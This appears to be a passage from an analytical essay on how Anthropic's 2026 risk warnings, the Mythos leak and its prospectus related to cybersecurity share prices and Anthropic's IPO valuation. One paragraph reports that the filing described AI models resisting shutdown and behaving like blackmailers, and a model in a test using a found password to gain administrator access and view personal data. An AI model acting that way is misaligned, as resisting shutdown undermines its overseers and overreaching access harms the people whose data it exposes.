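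The leak was the second of three occasions in 2026 when news from Anthropic coincided with a fall in these shares. The first came on 20 February, when the company announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. According to the security vendor Penligent, Bloomberg reported a sell-off across several cybersecurity companies, even though the tool was only a limited preview and CrowdStrike sells a different kind of product. Investors were already nervous about such companies. A week later, AM 920 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 2/27/2026* (2026) reported that investors were still selling shares in companies that could lose out to AI.

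Shares in four cybersecurity companies fell on Thursday 9 April, two days after Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* gives closing losses of 7.5% for CrowdStrike, 11.4% for Zscaler, 5.4% for SentinelOne and 3.9% for Palo Alto Networks. The main market indexes rose that day, so a general market decline doesn't explain the falls. However, the two-day delay makes it harder to attribute them to the announcement, because other news could have affected prices in the meantime. CrowdStrike had also said on 6 April that it would spend up to another $500 million buying back its own shares, which would tend to support their price.

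After the April fall, CrowdStrike's shares stood at $394.68, still slightly above their price before the leak. They then rose substantially. UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* lists prices, apparently adjusted for a later share split, of $101.92 for 4 March and $179.77 for 4 June, a rise of 76%. If investors believed in March that Mythos would ruin the company, most had changed their minds by the summer.

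### Competition or danger

It is tempting to treat these falls as proof that Anthropic's warnings frightened the market. But a fall in security companies' shares is not what we would expect if investors were mainly worried about attacks, since a burglary wave is good for locksmiths. Different beliefs about a model like Mythos should move prices in different directions:

| What investors believe | Shares in security companies | Value of Anthropic |
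|---|---|---|
| The model will help attackers | Rise, because customers need more protection | Unclear, since sales may grow but so may regulation |
| The model will replace security products | Fall | Rises |
| The developer can't control the model | Unclear | Falls, if customers or governments react |

The falls in share prices are consistent with investors believing that the model will replace security products. StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) says investors feared Mythos would detect threats so well that customers would need fewer traditional services. Barchart's *Claude Mythos Sends CrowdStrike Plunging* describes a similar worry, that companies would move their security budgets to AI developers.

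Analysts at the investment bank Stephens thought the market had misunderstood the leak. Kumaresan quotes them as calling AI a "cyber threat accelerant" that would make security products more necessary. They argued that the "cyber capabilities" in Anthropic's draft referred to how attackers might misuse the model and had little to do with replacing security products. CrowdStrike's later recovery is consistent with their view, although it could have had many causes.

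The February episode is the best evidence that shares could fall without a warning about AI's dangers. They fell while Anthropic was advertising a helpful product, with no talk of a model too dangerous to release. Investors seem to have reacted to what Anthropic's models could do, whether the company presented it as a service or as a threat.

This gives some support to the hype argument, because investors appear to have believed the Mythos warning that the model was powerful. But the argument holds only if warnings also bring money to the companies that give them. A fall in CrowdStrike's shares doesn't show that anyone invested more in Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares at the time. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a private funding round in May, a month after the announcement, but its revenue was also growing fast, from $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 to $16.2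 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus, which describes its business, its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and published the prospectus on 26 October. Its risk factors included the possibility that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

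The section on risks was very long. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page document. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 of 335, and found that SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the number of words:

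| Company | Words about risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

The length of a company's risk disclosures doesn't tell us much about how dangerous its technology is. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which are not generally seen as a threat to human survival, yet it wrote nearly three-quarters as much about its risks as Anthropic did. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

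In its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also described the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic warned that it might become less able to measure how well its models follow their developers' intentions, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company also said its existing safeguards "are incomplete" and might fail.

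### Why the law makes the warning hard to interpret

American securities law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves one out and its share price later collapses. Nobody is likely to sue over a prospectus that was too pessimistic, so lawyers have good reason to include any danger they can think of. Anthropic's lawyers could hardly leave out one that its chief executive had discussed in public for years.

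The State of AI argues that the prospectus should count for more than Anthropic's earlier warnings, because talking about existential risk had been an easy way for the company to stand out from competitors, while a statement in a prospectus carries legal liability. That liability is a good reason to trust the facts in the prospectus, such as the account of the break-ins, but a much weaker reason to trust the prediction. It falls mainly on companies that say too little, so it doesn't discourage an insincere company from adding a frightening paragraph.

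The warning is weak evidence of marketing for the same reason. A sincere company, a cynical one and one that hadn't considered the risk until its lawyers raised it would probably all have printed something similar. Under the odds rule for costly signals, a statement that any company in Anthropic's position would make multiplies the odds of sincerity by about 1, which leaves them almost unchanged.

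The wording of a compulsory warning is more revealing, because the company has some choice over it. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". He points out that it mentioned existential risk only in the passive voice. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which reports that some people were worried without saying whether Anthropic agreed. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also thinks it understated its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

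Mills, by contrast, called these some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of stock market listings. Both judgements can be right, because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people believe. The phrase "concerns have been raised" is very mild compared with Evan Hubinger's post in September.

The document Anthropic wrote for investors used less frightening language than its employees' posts on social media. This counts against the idea that it was deliberately using fear to attract investors, though cautious lawyers might have toned down the text whatever the company wanted.

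### What Anthropic chose to tell investors

Other parts of Anthropic's pitch were voluntary. The founders wrote in a letter to shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". In the video for investors, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and said the company had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

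So Anthropic did mention danger in its sales pitch, but as a problem it was well placed to handle. A warning used this way advertises the company's carefulness more than the power of its models. Any exaggeration would then be about Anthropic's ability to keep AI safe.

Mowshowitz also found that the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", or using its AI to build better AI. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed this. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, objects that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about this process while boasting to investors that it is their "competitive advantage" (quoted in Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026).

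Tegmark's complaint is stronger than the usual one about hype because the same process appears in both the warning and the business plan. But it doesn't show that the warning raised any money. An investor who reads that Anthropic expects its models to improve one another already has a reason to buy the shares, and a warning that the models might kill everyone doesn't increase the expected profits.

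Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about risks to people other than investors. He writes that the prospectus grew out of the railway manias and that AI needs a second one for the public. An investor prospectus is a poor guide to public danger because its purpose is to protect people who can choose whether to invest.

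### From $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion

If frightening people about AI makes AI companies more valuable, the autumn of 2026 should have been very good for Anthropic. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's reply, Amodei's essay and the prospectus all came within seven weeks. Estimates of the company's value then moved like this:

| Date | Value | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| May | $965 billion | Price in the last private funding round |
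| October | Up to $2 trillion | Rumoured value at listing |
| 6 November | As low as $1.1 trillion | Bids that some investors were considering |
| About 10 November | $1.26 to $1.40 trillion | Official range of $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November | About $1.5 trillion | Final price of $83 a share |
| 19 November | About $1.75 trillion | Closing price of $97.17 on the first day |

The figures from early November come from *Anthropic's IPO Is Cratering* (Tangermann, 2026) and *越来越多人看跌Anthropic* (陶, 2026), a Chinese article about people betting against the company. The last figure assumes the same number of shares as the $1.5 trillion valuation.

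Demand was stronger than the pessimistic reports had suggested. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares but sold about 980 million, at a price above the top of its range, and raised $81.3 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, calls the listing the largest on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed 17% above the offer price, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows that day.

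People who think warnings about AI attract investors can point out that Anthropic was worth over 50% more than in May, after its most alarming autumn yet, while those who think warnings deter investors can reply that it listed for $500 billion less than rumoured. Amodei rang the opening bell on the morning of the listing and promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe, even under business pressure. The shares then closed 13% below their opening price but 17% above what the first buyers had paid, so whether the reaction to his speech looks negative or positive depends on which price is used for comparison.

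The method used for CrowdStrike doesn't work on a share's first day of trading either. A new share has no previous closing price and no trading history from which to estimate a beta. Banks also tend to price new shares below what investors would pay, so a first-day rise is normal and isn't evidence about the effect of warnings.

### Other explanations for the price

Several things besides the warnings affected Anthropic's value that autumn:

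- **Slower growth.** Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Most companies would be delighted, but it was a slowdown for Anthropic, and Fortune reported on 2 November that costs had jumped too.
- **A falling market.** On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell by 5.56% in a single day.
- **The midterm elections.** After the Democrats' victory, investors began to weigh the chance of tighter rules on AI and data centres.
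- **A new product.** Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at a much lower price than its predecessor.
- **Scarce shares.** Sam Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI plans to list in 2027.
- **Anthropic's legal form.** The company is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this might lead some investors to value it less.

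If Anthropic had already been listed, with a hypothetical beta of 1.5, its shares would have been expected to lose roughly 8% in the fall of 5 November. The drop from $2 trillion to the top of the official range was 30%, so more than 20 percentage points would still need another explanation, such as slower growth or politics. Or the drop may have been smaller than it seemed, because the $2 trillion figure was only a rumour.

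The elections are harder to adjust for than the other items because warnings may have affected them. If extinction warnings helped elect politicians who want stricter rules, and those rules reduce what Anthropic can earn, then warnings lower its value partly through the elections. A researcher who subtracted the effect of the elections would also remove part of the effect of the warnings, which they were trying to measure.

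Betting markets give a little evidence from before the prospectus. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, bettors gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). People were still talking about $2 trillion in late October, so the September warnings didn't ruin expectations or obviously raise them. Most of the decline came within about two weeks in November, when the bad financial and political news arrived. Bettors were also poor forecasters. On 10 November they put the chance of a close below $1.25 trillion at 36%, and the company finished about $500 billion above that level.

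### Why investors bought

Press accounts mostly give ordinary reasons for the demand for Anthropic's shares. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, credits the popularity of the Claude models and the company's programming tool, Claude Code. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst quoted by Stan, thought the listing helped reassure the market about AI's potential. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) reports that the sale went ahead "despite" fears of a bubble and public anxiety that AI threatens lives and jobs.

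These accounts are journalists' and analysts' interpretations, and investors don't always know or admit why they bought something. Still, they fit Swoboda and colleagues' suggestion that ChatGPT, not talk of doom, set off the earlier boom in AI funding. Cal Newport's second-hand report of investors complaining about frightening talk is also consistent with that suggestion.

The sale shows that the warnings didn't scare off enough investors to matter, but not that they attracted any. People buy cigarettes in packets that carry legally required health warnings, but nobody concludes that the warnings are why they buy them.

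A high share price also doesn't show that investors think the warnings are false, because the price can stay high even if every shareholder sees a serious chance of extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a share will be worth $100 if AI goes well and nothing if AI kills everyone, and that an investor puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Compared with bank deposits or government bonds, the share is still worth about $100 to that investor, not $90, because those would be equally worthless after an extinction.

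The share price should respond much more to the risk of smaller disasters than to the risk of human extinction. If an accident bankrupted Anthropic but spared the rest of the economy, its shareholders would lose money they could have kept by investing elsewhere. So a warning about lawsuits, a ban or a large cyberattack might lower the price. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation.

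The September warnings also put the listing at risk. David Sacks said that it "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became "intertwined with the public capital markets". Neither stopped the sale, but a company that planned the warnings as publicity would have been putting $81 billion at considerable risk.

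### What a clean test would need

Coxon's warning came at a known time and did not accompany a new product, but Anthropic was still private, so it had no daily share price to study. Its valuation changed mainly at funding rounds, which were months apart and reflected everything that had happened in between.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, the next warning will be easier to study. Amodei's essay of 30 November was a poor early test because he announced a pause on releases the same week, so any change in the price would combine investors' reaction to the danger with their reaction to lost sales. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to estimate a reliable beta.

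A researcher would in any case need many warnings to detect an effect. Suppose a warning raises Anthropic's share price by 1%, but the company's abnormal return typically varies by 3% a day for unrelated reasons. A single observation would almost certainly miss the effect. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so it would take about 36 separate warnings to reduce it to 0.5%, half the size of the effect. Several warnings in one week about the same resignation would count as only one.

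If a warning makes all AI companies look more powerful, as the hype argument implies, the share prices of Anthropic and its competitors will rise together. Comparing Anthropic only with other AI companies would hide this effect, so the researcher should also compare AI companies as a group with the rest of the market. They should choose the dates and the length of the period before looking at the prices because, as the CrowdStrike figures show, choosing a different hour or day can easily change the result.

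Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by adapting the pricing experiment suggested for customers and asking professional investors what they would pay for a share in an invented AI company. One extra group could read only that the company's models are very capable, without any warning. If that group offered as much as the group that read the warning, investors would be paying for the capability, and fear would add nothing to the price.
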